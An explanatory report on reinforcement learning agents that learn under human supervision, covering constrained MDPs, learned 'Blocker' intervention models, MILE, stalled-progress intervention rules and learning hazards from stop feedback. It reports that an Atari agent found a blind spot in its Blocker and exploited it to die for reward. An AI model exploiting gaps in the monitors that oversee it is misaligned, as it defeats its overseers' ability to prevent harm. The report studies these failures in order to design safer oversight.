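# Learning When to Ask for Human Help While Learning Which Actions Are Unsafe

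## An agent that learns by trial under a human who can stop it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. A bad trial does no harm in a simulator, but on a road or a factory floor some errors are unacceptable even once. One remedy is to have a person watch the agent and stop it when necessary. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early formal treatment of this arrangement. A human spent four hours overseeing an agent as it played Atari video games, and a second program then learned to imitate the human's decisions to block actions. The scheme prevented every catastrophe when the class of catastrophes was simple, but the researchers projected that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour.

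A person who supervises an agent gives it evidence about when that person will step in and, separately, about which actions are unsafe. An agent that learns both can use them to decide whether to act, avoid an action or ask for help.

### Learning by trial

A cart that carries goods through a warehouse can serve as an example. At each step the cart is in a *state*, which consists of its position, its load and what its sensors detect in the aisle ahead. It chooses an *action*, such as turning or slowing down, and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the immediate result. The reward might be 10 for a delivery and −0.1 for each second on the way. The cart then reaches a new state and chooses again. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

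The aim is a high total over time, not a high next reward. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone with a low battery that serves a crowd of network users: staying put earns more now and may end the mission. The quantity to maximise is therefore the *return*,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps further off counts for about 37% of its face value.

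A *value function* predicts this return. One version, $Q(s,a)$, gives the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Many algorithms learn it by adjusting the old prediction after each step, moving it part of the way towards the sum of the reward received and the discounted prediction for the next state.

The agent can learn only if it sometimes tries actions that do not look best, which is called *exploration*. A common method is to pick the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with a small probability $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, a cart that makes a thousand decisions in a shift makes about fifty of them at random. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) note in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a model-free robot, which learns without a model of how its actions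 change the world, cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one.

Subtracting a large penalty from the reward for each collision is an unreliable fix. Bista points out that with a penalty of 100, the agent may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the penalty has the wrong scale, or if its value function extrapolates badly. The agent also learns nothing from the penalty until its first collision.

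### A budget for safety cost

The usual formal alternative keeps harm and reward apart. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the loop just described: states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, on the assumption that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next. A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a safety cost $c(s,a)$ at every step and a budget $d$, a limit that the designer sets in advance:

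$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected safety cost stays within the budget. It can learn to estimate an action's future safety cost in the same way as its future reward, with a second value function $Q_C(s,a)$ called a *safety critic*.

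An agent's policy changes from episode to episode while it learns, so it matters when the budget applies. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, require every policy the agent uses during training, not only the final one, to meet the budget. Their formulation allows slow or clumsy behaviour during training, but not unsafe behaviour.

Even this constraint allows runs that far exceed the budget, because it limits only the average cost. Suppose a collision costs 100, everything else costs nothing, and the budget is 2. Ignoring discounting, a policy that collides in one run out of a hundred has an expected cost of 1 and satisfies the constraint, but the run with the collision costs fifty times the budget. When costs are never negative, an expected-cost limit of $d$ guarantees only that a run reaches a total cost of $\ell$ with probability at most $d/\ell$, which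 is 2% for a collision in this example. Discounting weakens the protection further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 200 adds about 13 to the total instead of 100.

The averaging can also happen within a run. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, observe that low costs early on can offset high costs later. In their example, a robot arrives in a narrow passage near people, and the risk from that position onward has to be acceptable, as well as the risk computed at the start of the mission. They therefore bound the expected cost of the remaining run after every history the agent can reach. Under this stronger condition, a policy that looks only at the current state can do strictly worse than one that remembers how the agent got there, because two histories with different allowances can lead to the same state. The condition bounds only the expected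 cost, so the actual cost of an unlucky continuation can still exceed the bound.

Other formulations limit the bad runs directly. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, require that the total cost $C$ of a run exceed a limit $\ell$ with probability at most $\epsilon$ (here a tolerated risk, not the exploration rate). They enforce this through a conservative bound that uses only the mean and variance of the cost. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the mean must be at least 4.4 standard deviations below the limit, which rules out some acceptable policies. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also pairs a safety budget with an allowed probability of violation. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constrains the highest cost at any moment of a run. In its strict form, this constraint forbids the agent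 from ever entering an unsafe region, but it is hard to evaluate because it depends on states the agent has not yet reached, and it can be pessimistic.

Even with a better constraint, the agent still needs a way to learn which actions carry the cost without harmful trials. Wendl and colleagues take this knowledge from a cautious fallback policy, which can come from earlier data or a simulator. Before each action, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if the fallback took over after that action. When the sum reaches the budget, the fallback acts instead. If no sufficiently cautious fallback is available, a person can take its place.

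### What the human does

People supervise learning agents in three ways, and the resulting data differ.

The human watches the agent as it runs and decides when to step in. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, calls this the human-gated setting. An *intervention* occurs when the human blocks or overrides an action without a request from the agent. If the human then controls the agent for a stretch of time, the intervention is a *takeover*. In HG-DAgger, one of the survey's examples, a driver takes the wheel from a learning car in unsafe states, and the driver's corrective actions become training examples. An intervention can thus both prevent harm and teach the agent, but the human must watch constantly. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the operator in existing systems generally remains responsible for monitoring the robot, choosing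 when to intervene and producing the correction.

*Answering requests.* The agent makes a *help request* when it stops and asks the human to give a judgement, supply an action or take control. The human doesn't have to watch all the time, but the agent has to recognise trouble before it happens. Wan and colleagues say that requests must come early enough to avoid failure and be selective enough to limit human effort. Someone also has to set the threshold for asking. According to *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), earlier methods of this kind need tuning for each task or a desired intervention rate fixed by hand. This adds to the expert's burden, and the criterion stays the same as the agent becomes more proficient.

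In labelling afterwards, the human judges a recording, for example by choosing the better of two runs or by scoring a single run moment by moment. Wan and colleagues describe reward sketching, in which an annotator draws a curve between 0 and 1 along the timeline of a robot video to mark progress towards the goal. A model trained on a small set of these curves then scores a much larger collection of videos. Labelling cannot undo harm in the recorded run, but the annotator can pause, rewind and judge steps at which a live supervisor would have had no time to react.

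The same person may stop the agent, answer its requests for help and label recordings of its behaviour. Gu and colleagues consider the human labour of intervention prohibitive in complex applications. They want a robot that can query its supervisor and explain its behaviour, as well as a supervisor who can stop it. For learning, though, records of stops, answers and labels need to be kept separate. A stop shows that the human objected at that moment. An answer covers only a situation in which the agent chose to ask. A label covers what the annotator saw on the recording, which may omit things outside the camera's view.

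### The chance of being stopped and the chance of doing harm

An agent can learn two models from these records. The *intervention model* estimates $q(s,a)$, the probability that the human will intervene if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The *constraint model* estimates $p(s,a)$, the probability that the action is unsafe. In some methods, the constraint model instead estimates the expected safety cost, as a safety critic does.

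The warehouse cart gives both a concrete meaning. The cart comes to a fork on its way to the loading bay. A narrow passage leads straight there, but its sensors cannot settle whether the passage is safe, since somebody may be kneeling behind a pallet. The cart has three options, with all costs in the same arbitrary units:

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Take the narrow passage | 0 if it is safe, 100 if it proves unsafe |
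| Take a detour | 3, for the lost time |
| Ask a supervisor | 1, for the supervisor's attention |

In this example, $p$ is the probability that the passage is unsafe, given what the cart can sense, and $q$ is the probability that the supervisor will stop the cart if it heads into the passage without asking.

The two numbers can differ greatly. A nervous supervisor may halt every cart at that passage, whether or not anyone is in it, and a supervisor looking at another screen will halt none. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found a similar difference among people who supervised a robot and redirected it by placing waypoints. Novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. When a novice relieves an expert at the end of a shift, $q$ at the fork may change within a minute, even though the danger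 in the passage stays the same.

### Violations and workload

Two outcomes matter for any method that uses these models. A *violation* is an event that breaks the true safety constraint, whether or not a human notices it. *Workload* is the human effort the method requires, measured in requests, interventions, minutes of watching or control, or reported strain.

An agent can easily avoid either violations or requests if it ignores the other. A cart that asks at every fork makes a thousand requests at a thousand forks. If the supervisor answers every request correctly, the cart commits no violations there, but the supervisor is in effect driving it. If the cart never asks, its violations depend on how good its own estimate of $p$ is, and early in training that estimate is not good. Comparing agents on violations alone would therefore favour constant asking, while comparing them on requests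 alone would favour never asking. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, write that for robots in general, fewer interventions may reduce cost, but withholding help that the robot needs can undermine safety or the completion of the task.

Fewer requests for help also don't necessarily mean less total human effort. A supervisor who never intervenes still spends time watching. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that total oversight can increase even when there are fewer takeovers, because the work may move into demonstrations, labels, audits and approvals.

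An agent can commit few violations and need little help from the supervisor, yet still do the job badly. A cart that always takes the detour never enters the passage and never asks the supervisor for help, but it incurs a penalty of 3 on every trip, even when the passage is empty. Violations and workload are therefore comparable only between agents that do the job about equally well.

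## Predicting when a human will intervene

The best-known early attempt to predict a supervisor's interventions is Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), which Saunders and colleagues used in their Atari experiments. Agents at the time learned such games from scratch over millions of frames, too many for a person to watch, so HIRL used the human only at the start.

### Imitating the person who blocks

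In HIRL, the human sees the state $s$ and the agent's proposed action $a$ at each step, before the action reaches the game. The human lets acceptable actions through but replaces a catastrophic one with a safe action $a^*$, and the agent then receives a penalty $r^*$ instead of the reward. In both cases the system stores the pair $(s,a)$ with a label that records whether the human blocked the action. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to predict these labels. Once it performs well on labels held out of its training, it permanently replaces the human.

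The Blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any that score above a threshold. A missed catastrophe is worse than a needless block, so the threshold can start very low and rise until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game.

In this report's terms, the Blocker is an intervention model, an estimate of $q(s,a)$. HIRL has no separate constraint model. It defines a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, so it also uses the prediction that a human would block an action as a prediction that the action is unsafe. The two probably matched well in the experiments, because the overseers were two of the researchers applying their own definition.

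Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not come close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on Level 1, which mostly happens when the Coyote touches it. A correct move at the last moment can prevent each of these, so the overseer had to recognise danger but did not have to play well. The overseer watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

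In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused no catastrophes and still played well, whereas agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in every game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents with other designs, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

A comparison agent that received the penalties but no blocks once the human had left never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced the problem to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied from one in a billion to 0.3. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers froze the agent's learning and removed the randomness from its choices. An agent that is still learning therefore needs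 the Blocker even after it seems to act safely.

### The Road Runner failure and the cost of labels

In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not eliminate deaths.

An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more easily than on Level 2, so it benefits when the Blocker fails to prevent such a death. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths stayed rare for 16 million frames and then rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The researchers presume that this position looked too unlike the training images for the Blocker to detect the danger. The agent found this gap in the Blocker's training through random exploration, and the reward reinforced the behaviour without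 the agent needing any intent to deceive.

Some of the gap came from bad labels. The researchers checked the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained the Blocker, which lowered the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. They attributed the remaining deaths to a training set too small for the variety of ways to die and to an agent that in effect kept searching for exceptions.

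More labels cost more human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}} .$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person must view to find each such example. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations per example, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rises to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, the estimate is at least a year.

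The formula implies that an agent that rarely acts unsafely provides few examples of unsafe actions. This happened in Space Invaders, where the agent started on the left, received penalties for shooting the left barrier and then stayed away from the other two. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours of labelling to see enough shots at those barriers, so they started some games with the agent at the centre or on the right.

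### Adding a model of the environment

Two later projects used a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the result of an action, to try to learn more from each hour of supervision.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) changes the agent that the human oversees. The agent generates random sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each and carries out the first action of the best sequence. A human blocks its unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps before a Blocker takes over. As in HIRL, the Blocker is an intervention model that also serves as the constraint model. The successful runs then give a model-free agent a head start.

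They tested the Blocker in Island Navigation, a small gridworld in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. *Recall* is the share of the human's blocks that the Blocker reproduces, and *precision* is the share of the Blocker's blocks that the human would also have made. After 1,000 labelled steps with the planning agent, recall was 100% and precision was 81%. With a model-free agent, they were 96% and 70%. After 2,000 steps, the Blocker trained with the planning agent made no errors on the test set, while the one trained with the model-free agent still had a precision of 78%.

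The number of catastrophes during training also fell. The Blockers in these runs had only 1,000 steps of human labels, so that they would not be perfect:

| Training method | Catastrophes, 4×4 grid | Catastrophes, Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planning first, then model-free | 49 | 100 |
| Planning first, then model-free, with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

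Planning without a Blocker did slightly better than a Blocker without planning on the small grid, and much better in Island Navigation. Much of the gain therefore came from the agent learning its task sooner rather than from better prediction of the human. The worlds are also tiny. A 4×4 grid with four moves has 64 state-action combinations, so a thousand labelled steps can cover most of what the Blocker will ever encounter. Dangerous situations unlike the training examples, which caused difficulty in Road Runner, rarely arise.

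A Blocker that judges only the next action has another limitation: it can act too late. A heavy cart may be doomed several metres before it hits anything, when its next move still looks harmless. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, call such an outcome a non-local catastrophe and address it with a method named MBHI. They train an ensemble of four Blockers and an ensemble of dynamics models. Before each action, MBHI simulates the next $C$ steps under the agent's current policy and computes

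$$\hat p(s_t) = \max_{1 \le j \le C} \bar B(\hat s_{t+j-1}, \hat a_{t+j-1}, \hat s_{t+j}),$$

where hats mark simulated states and actions, and $\bar B$ is the average catastrophe probability across the ensembles. If the worst step in the simulation exceeds a threshold, between 0.96 and 0.99 in the experiments, a planner replaces the agent's action with a safer one. The result depends on the agent's policy as well as its position. An agent that already steers around an obstacle can pass the point at which MBHI would stop a clumsier one.

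MBHI is harder to place among the two models than the name Blocker suggests. Its labels record whether a person considers a state dangerous, and in the experiments only the obstacle itself counted as dangerous. The network is therefore closer to a constraint model, and it is used instead of a model of the supervisor to decide when to block.

Xu and colleagues compared MBHI with a version of HIRL that used the same Blocker and replaced actions in the same way. In the PuckWorld task, HIRL kept the puck away from the obstacle when the puck could stop at once, but failed when it had to brake several steps ahead. HIRL also failed with a simulated robot arm and a four-legged walker. MBHI came close to zero catastrophes in both variants of PuckWorld and reduced them in the other tasks. Looking further ahead than necessary added little safety and took more computing time. A look-ahead that is too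 short misses the danger, so the designer has to know roughly how far ahead trouble begins.

The labelling took about three hours for the puck and the arm and about five for the walker. Xu and colleagues kept this time short by hiding the penalty for catastrophes from the agent, so that the agent would not learn to avoid obstacles too soon, and by sometimes starting the agent next to an obstacle. These measures lower $\rho$ in the formula for human time, but on a physical robot they would mean seeking out the situations that supervision is meant to prevent.

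### MILE: what the human expects the robot to do

HIRL's overseer sees each action before it happens, but a person watching a robot arm usually has to decide whether to intervene based on what they expect the arm to do. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) includes this expectation in an explicit model of intervention. In its example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. A person is likely to step in if the jar is glass, because they predict a collision and the result would be bad, and less likely to if it is plastic.

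MILE expresses the probability of an intervention as

$$P(\nu = 1 \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[\Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)\Big].$$

The variable $\nu$ is 1 if the human intervenes and 0 if not. $\pi_h$ is the human's policy, the probability that they would take each action if they were in control. $\hat\pi$ is their *mental model* of the robot, the probability they assign to each action it might take. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of an action for the task, and $c$ is the cost of intervening. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: $\Phi(-1)$ is 0.16, $\Phi(0)$ is 0.5 and $\Phi(1)$ is 0.84. Statisticians call a formula that uses $\Phi$ in this way a probit model.

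Suppose a supervisor of the warehouse cart would brake, which is worth 5, and expects the cart to drive on, which is worth 3. If stepping in carries a penalty of 1, the probability of an intervention is $\Phi(5-3-1)$, or 84%. If the supervisor has to walk across the hall to reach the cart and the penalty is 3, the probability falls to $\Phi(5-3-3)$, or 16%, even though the danger is the same.

The robot does not know $Q$, and MILE removes it from the formula. It assumes that the human chooses better actions exponentially more often, with $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Taking logarithms gives

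$$\ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'),$$

so differences in the human's preferences can replace differences in value, and the method needs no reward function. Two networks remain to be learned. One represents the mental model $\hat\pi$. The other stands for $\pi_h$ and is also the robot's new policy, so the robot learns to act as the human would.

Training combines two objectives with equal weight. The networks learn to predict at every step whether the human intervened, and the policy learns to reproduce the human's action at the steps when the human intervened.

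Because the first objective covers every step, MILE also learns from steps where the human did nothing. The supervisor with a cost of 1 stays out with probability 84% if they expect the cart to do as well as they would, and 16% if they expect it to do worse by 2. A step without an intervention therefore multiplies the odds of the first case over the second by about five. This inference requires the supervisor to be watching and to predict the robot correctly. Korkmaz and Bıyık list the assumption of an accurate mental model among MILE's limitations.

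MILE has an intervention model but no constraint model, so it represents both a broken jar and a slow grasp only as low values of $Q$. It predicts interventions from the state alone, not from the action the robot has chosen, because the human has not seen that action. After training, the robot keeps the policy and discards the mental model, so MILE improves the robot's behaviour but does not determine when the robot should ask for help.

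Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE in simulation on a lunar lander and three robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After one round of training, MILE did at least as well on all four tasks as the other methods, which received the same number of interventions. On two of the tasks, they also trained it over 20 short rounds. It matched the success rate of the expert that supplied the corrections within 10 rounds, and later exceeded it. However, the simulated humans intervened according to MILE's own formula, so these results are good evidence that MILE learns efficiently if people behave as it assumes, but they don't show whether people do.

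The experiments with people are more informative on that point. A real robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole with very little clearance, starting from a policy that could not do it. With three supervised attempts per round, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, while three other imitation methods hardly improved. Ten participants aged 20 to 28 then supervised the same task and took control for around 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network or a rule that always predicts no intervention. This supports the model only narrowly, because the participants were few and close in age, and they supervised only one task.

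The fitted cost $c$ is a setting that makes the predictions work, not a measurement of anyone's effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned it separately for each task, along with the standard deviation of the normal distribution. For the real robot they used a cost of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. With these values, the formula gives a 24% chance of intervention even when the human expects the robot to do exactly as well as they would.

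### People respond to stalled progress

MILE's formula uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that history matters a great deal in predicting interventions. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained an expert policy for each task and used its value function to score the robot's behaviour. The robot's chosen action scored about equally well, relative to the best one available, whether or not the human was intervening. But people tended to step in when the value of the robot's situation had recently levelled off or dropped.

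Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple rule. With $V^*(s)$ for the expert's value of state $s$, the human intervenes at step $t$ with probability $\alpha$ if

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta,$$

and with probability $\beta$ otherwise. The window $k$ sets how far back the comparison reaches, and $\delta$ sets how little progress counts as a stall. Participants in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reported similar cues: a robot that stopped, slowed down or went back over explored ground. *UniIntervene* (2026) relies on the same cue: a learned module intervenes in the human's place after sustained stagnation.

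The finding partly reflects the study's design. Participants were asked to intervene when the robot was unsuccessful or made too little progress, so interventions after a stall are expected. An overseer told to block only catastrophes, as in HIRL, would probably intervene at different times. The result is still evidence against using models that consider only the present moment for ordinary robot training, where people intervene for many reasons besides safety.

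In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) report from their earlier work that people tend to intervene earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot appears more competent. This also fits MILE poorly, because its formula makes an intervention less likely when people expect more of the robot.

### Testing an intervention model

Missed interventions lower an intervention model's recall, and false alarms lower its precision. Moving the threshold trades one against the other, so neither number means much alone. Prakash and colleagues' Blocker for the model-free agent had 100% recall after 750 labelled steps, but only 52% precision and 55% accuracy. Together, these figures imply that it also blocked nearly nine out of ten safe actions.

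Accuracy is a poor measure when interventions are rare. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared their progress rule on held-out human data with a rule that reacts to poor actions and with random guesses made at the human rate of intervention. They reported the precision and recall below. The other columns follow from those figures and an intervention rate of about 8.4% of steps, which the random guesser's score implies. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

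| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | – | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% | 8% | 85% |
| Poor action | 11% | 45% | 18% | 66% |
| Stalled progress | 18% | 61% | 27% | 73% |

A predictor that always outputs "no intervention" is the most accurate but is useless, so Teegavarapu and colleagues tuned their rule for F1. Their rule is the best of the group, but it misses about 40% of interventions and more than 80% of its alarms are false, so it is far from a substitute for a supervisor. F1 treats misses and false alarms alike, which suits their purpose of simulating human behaviour. For a Blocker, it would be better to fix the tolerable rate of misses and report the number of false alarms at that rate.

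When catastrophes are rare, even a perfect test score is limited evidence that a Blocker is safe. If a Blocker catches all of 120 independent catastrophic examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. In Road Runner, the test examples would also have had to include the corner at the top of the screen, which the agent reached only after millions of frames. Held-out frames from the same early agent cannot reveal such a gap, but it can be found by testing the Blocker on other agents, particularly agents with a reason to get past it, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong.

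Reaction time complicates the scoring. In HIRL the game waited for the human, so each label belonged to the action that caused it. A live supervisor needs a moment to notice and respond. If a cart makes ten decisions a second and its supervisor takes 0.8 seconds, the label arrives eight steps after the mistake. A model that flags the mistake immediately is then scored as raising eight false alarms, and a model trained on exact timestamps learns to predict interventions too late. Wang and colleagues allow for some imprecision in timing. Their model takes the robot's whole motion as input, estimates the probability that a correction has occurred by each moment, and averages that estimate over a 1.2-second window around the observed correction. If a takeover lasts fifty steps, only its start is hard to predict, so counting every step as a success overstates how well the model predicts interventions.

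A model may also rank situations correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. It is *calibrated* if, among all the steps to which it assigns 20%, the human intervenes at about one in five. Training on rare events often makes calibration worse. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues gave blocked and allowed actions equal total weight so that the Blocker would learn to recognize the rare blocked actions. If only one action in a hundred is blocked, an output of 0.5 from an otherwise perfectly calibrated classifier trained this way corresponds to a real probability of 1%. That is harmless if the output is only compared with a hand-tuned threshold, but it is a serious error if the agent uses the number to decide whether a delay is worthwhile.

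The distortion can be corrected afterwards using separate data. *When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) did this for assistive devices that predict a user's next action, and reduced miscalibration about tenfold without changing accuracy. Predicting when a human will intervene is a related task, and the correction should carry over because it adjusts only the probabilities.

Predictions have to be calibrated for each supervisor, not only on average. Suppose a novice intervenes at 30% of steps and an expert at 2%, and each supplies half the data. A model that always predicts 16% is calibrated on the pooled data but badly wrong for both people. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants so that the rule would transfer to new tasks, but this leaves out differences between people. In MILE, the cost $c$ could represent these differences, but Korkmaz and Bıyık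 set it by task, not by person. A short period of fresh data is therefore needed from each new supervisor before anyone relies on the predicted probabilities. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends that researchers report intervention rates together with the detector and the data used to calibrate it, because the results depend heavily on calibration and the choice of threshold.

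## Learning which actions are unsafe from human feedback

Even a well-calibrated intervention model predicts only what the supervisor will do. The agent needs a constraint model to estimate how dangerous an action is, and it can learn one from a supervisor's stops, takeovers, labels or demonstrations.

### What a constraint model can output

The simplest constraint model is a forbidden set of states or actions that the agent must avoid. For the warehouse cart, it might contain every position within half a metre of a person. A planner can steer around this set, but the set does not distinguish a slight risk of collision from a certain one. A probability $p(s,a)$ does, and a designer can still turn it into a set by choosing a threshold. A cost per step $c(s,a)$ can also record how serious the harm is, and a constrained Markov decision process requires this kind of cost for its budget.

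Where Xu and colleagues simulated several steps ahead to catch danger that begins earlier, a safety critic learns the forecast during training, using the Bellman equation

$$Q_C(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_C(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the agent's policy chooses there. The expected future cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the discounted forecast from the next step.

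Suppose the cart can be in an aisle, at the top of a ramp, or at the foot of the ramp and moving too fast to stop. At the foot it hits a barrier, which costs 1 and ends the run. If it drives on from the aisle, it reaches the ramp on half of its trips and otherwise finishes safely. If it drives on from the top, it reaches the foot too fast 80% of the time and otherwise finishes safely. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the critic's values are:

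| State | Immediate cost | $Q_C$ for driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Foot of the ramp | 1 | 1 |
| Top of the ramp | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 |
| Aisle | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.32 |

Without discounting, the three values would be 1, 0.8 and 0.4, which are the probabilities of a collision from each state. A one-step model would show no cost in the aisle or at the top of the ramp.

The critic's estimates start at zero, so the first collision raises only the estimate at the foot of the ramp. The next update at the top of the ramp passes part of that increase back one state, and a later update in the aisle passes part of it back another. The estimates also depend on the policy. If the cart learns to brake on the ramp and then reaches the foot too fast only 10% of the time, the estimate in the aisle falls to 0.04, an eighth of what it was, even though the cart behaves the same way in the aisle.

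The equation requires $c$ at every step. People rarely supply that much information, so most of the methods below differ in how they handle the steps where $c$ is missing.

### Inferring hazards from stops

A stop does not reveal what the supervisor objected to, and it prevents the agent from seeing what would have happened next. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore modelled how a supervisor's stops arise and worked backwards to the hazards. In their model, the probability of a stop in state $s$ is

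$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\big(-\alpha\, V_C(s)\big),$$

where $V_C(s)$ is the expected discounted cost if the agent continues with policy $\pi$, the same forecast that a safety critic makes. The number $\alpha$ sets how readily the supervisor stops the agent, and the discount factor inside $V_C$ sets how far ahead the supervisor looks.

A supervisor with $\alpha = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9 stops the cart 28% of the time in the aisle and 51% of the time at the top of the ramp. With $\alpha = 3$, these rise to 62% and 88%. With $\alpha = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.5, the supervisor looks less far ahead and stops the cart in the aisle only 10% of the time.

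The formula as a whole is an intervention model, although it takes the agent's policy rather than a single action, and the cost function $c$ inside it is a constraint model. To learn $c$, Poletti and colleagues describe each state and action by a list of features and give each feature an unknown weight. They start from a prior distribution over the weights and update it using the states where the supervisor stopped the agent and the runs with no stop. Calculating the updated distribution exactly is impractical, so they approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a small change to the weights and tends to keep changes that fit the data better.

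Under this model, an agent cannot tell a cautious supervisor from a dangerous environment by stops alone, because doubling $\alpha$ has the same effect as doubling every cost. Poletti and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 1. This choice matters because their agent subtracts the estimated cost from its reward instead of keeping the cost within a budget, so the scale of the cost determines how much reward is needed to outweigh a hazard.

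Poletti and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards. The agent had to reach a goal among five fixed hazards. A simulated teacher that followed the formula interacted with it 100 times, giving 10 pieces of feedback each time. The resulting agent had a lower constraint cost than three agents that had received no feedback about hazards, and it collected about five times the reward of the best of them. This comparison is weak. An agent that ignores hazards should be able to collect at least as much reward as one that avoids them, so the other agents had probably not mastered the task. The paper plots the accumulated constraint cost without stating the totals, and it includes no agent that knows the true hazards.

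They tested the formula itself by surveying 100 volunteers, who each watched nine videos of an agent and marked whether and when they would stop it. In three of the four videos whose results the paper shows, the median stopping time was close to one the formula produced. But the researchers tried several discount factors and counted a match with any of them, so the formula fits typical stopping times only loosely.

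*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) also studies an emergency stop, with a probability of intervention for each state and action, but it uses the interventions to recover the expert's best policy rather than to locate hazards. Its experiments include supervisors who react with a delay, which the 2023 formula does not model.

### Turning takeovers into inequalities

A takeover provides more information than a stop because the human also shows how to recover. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which uses the recovery, the moment of the takeover and the periods when the human did not intervene.

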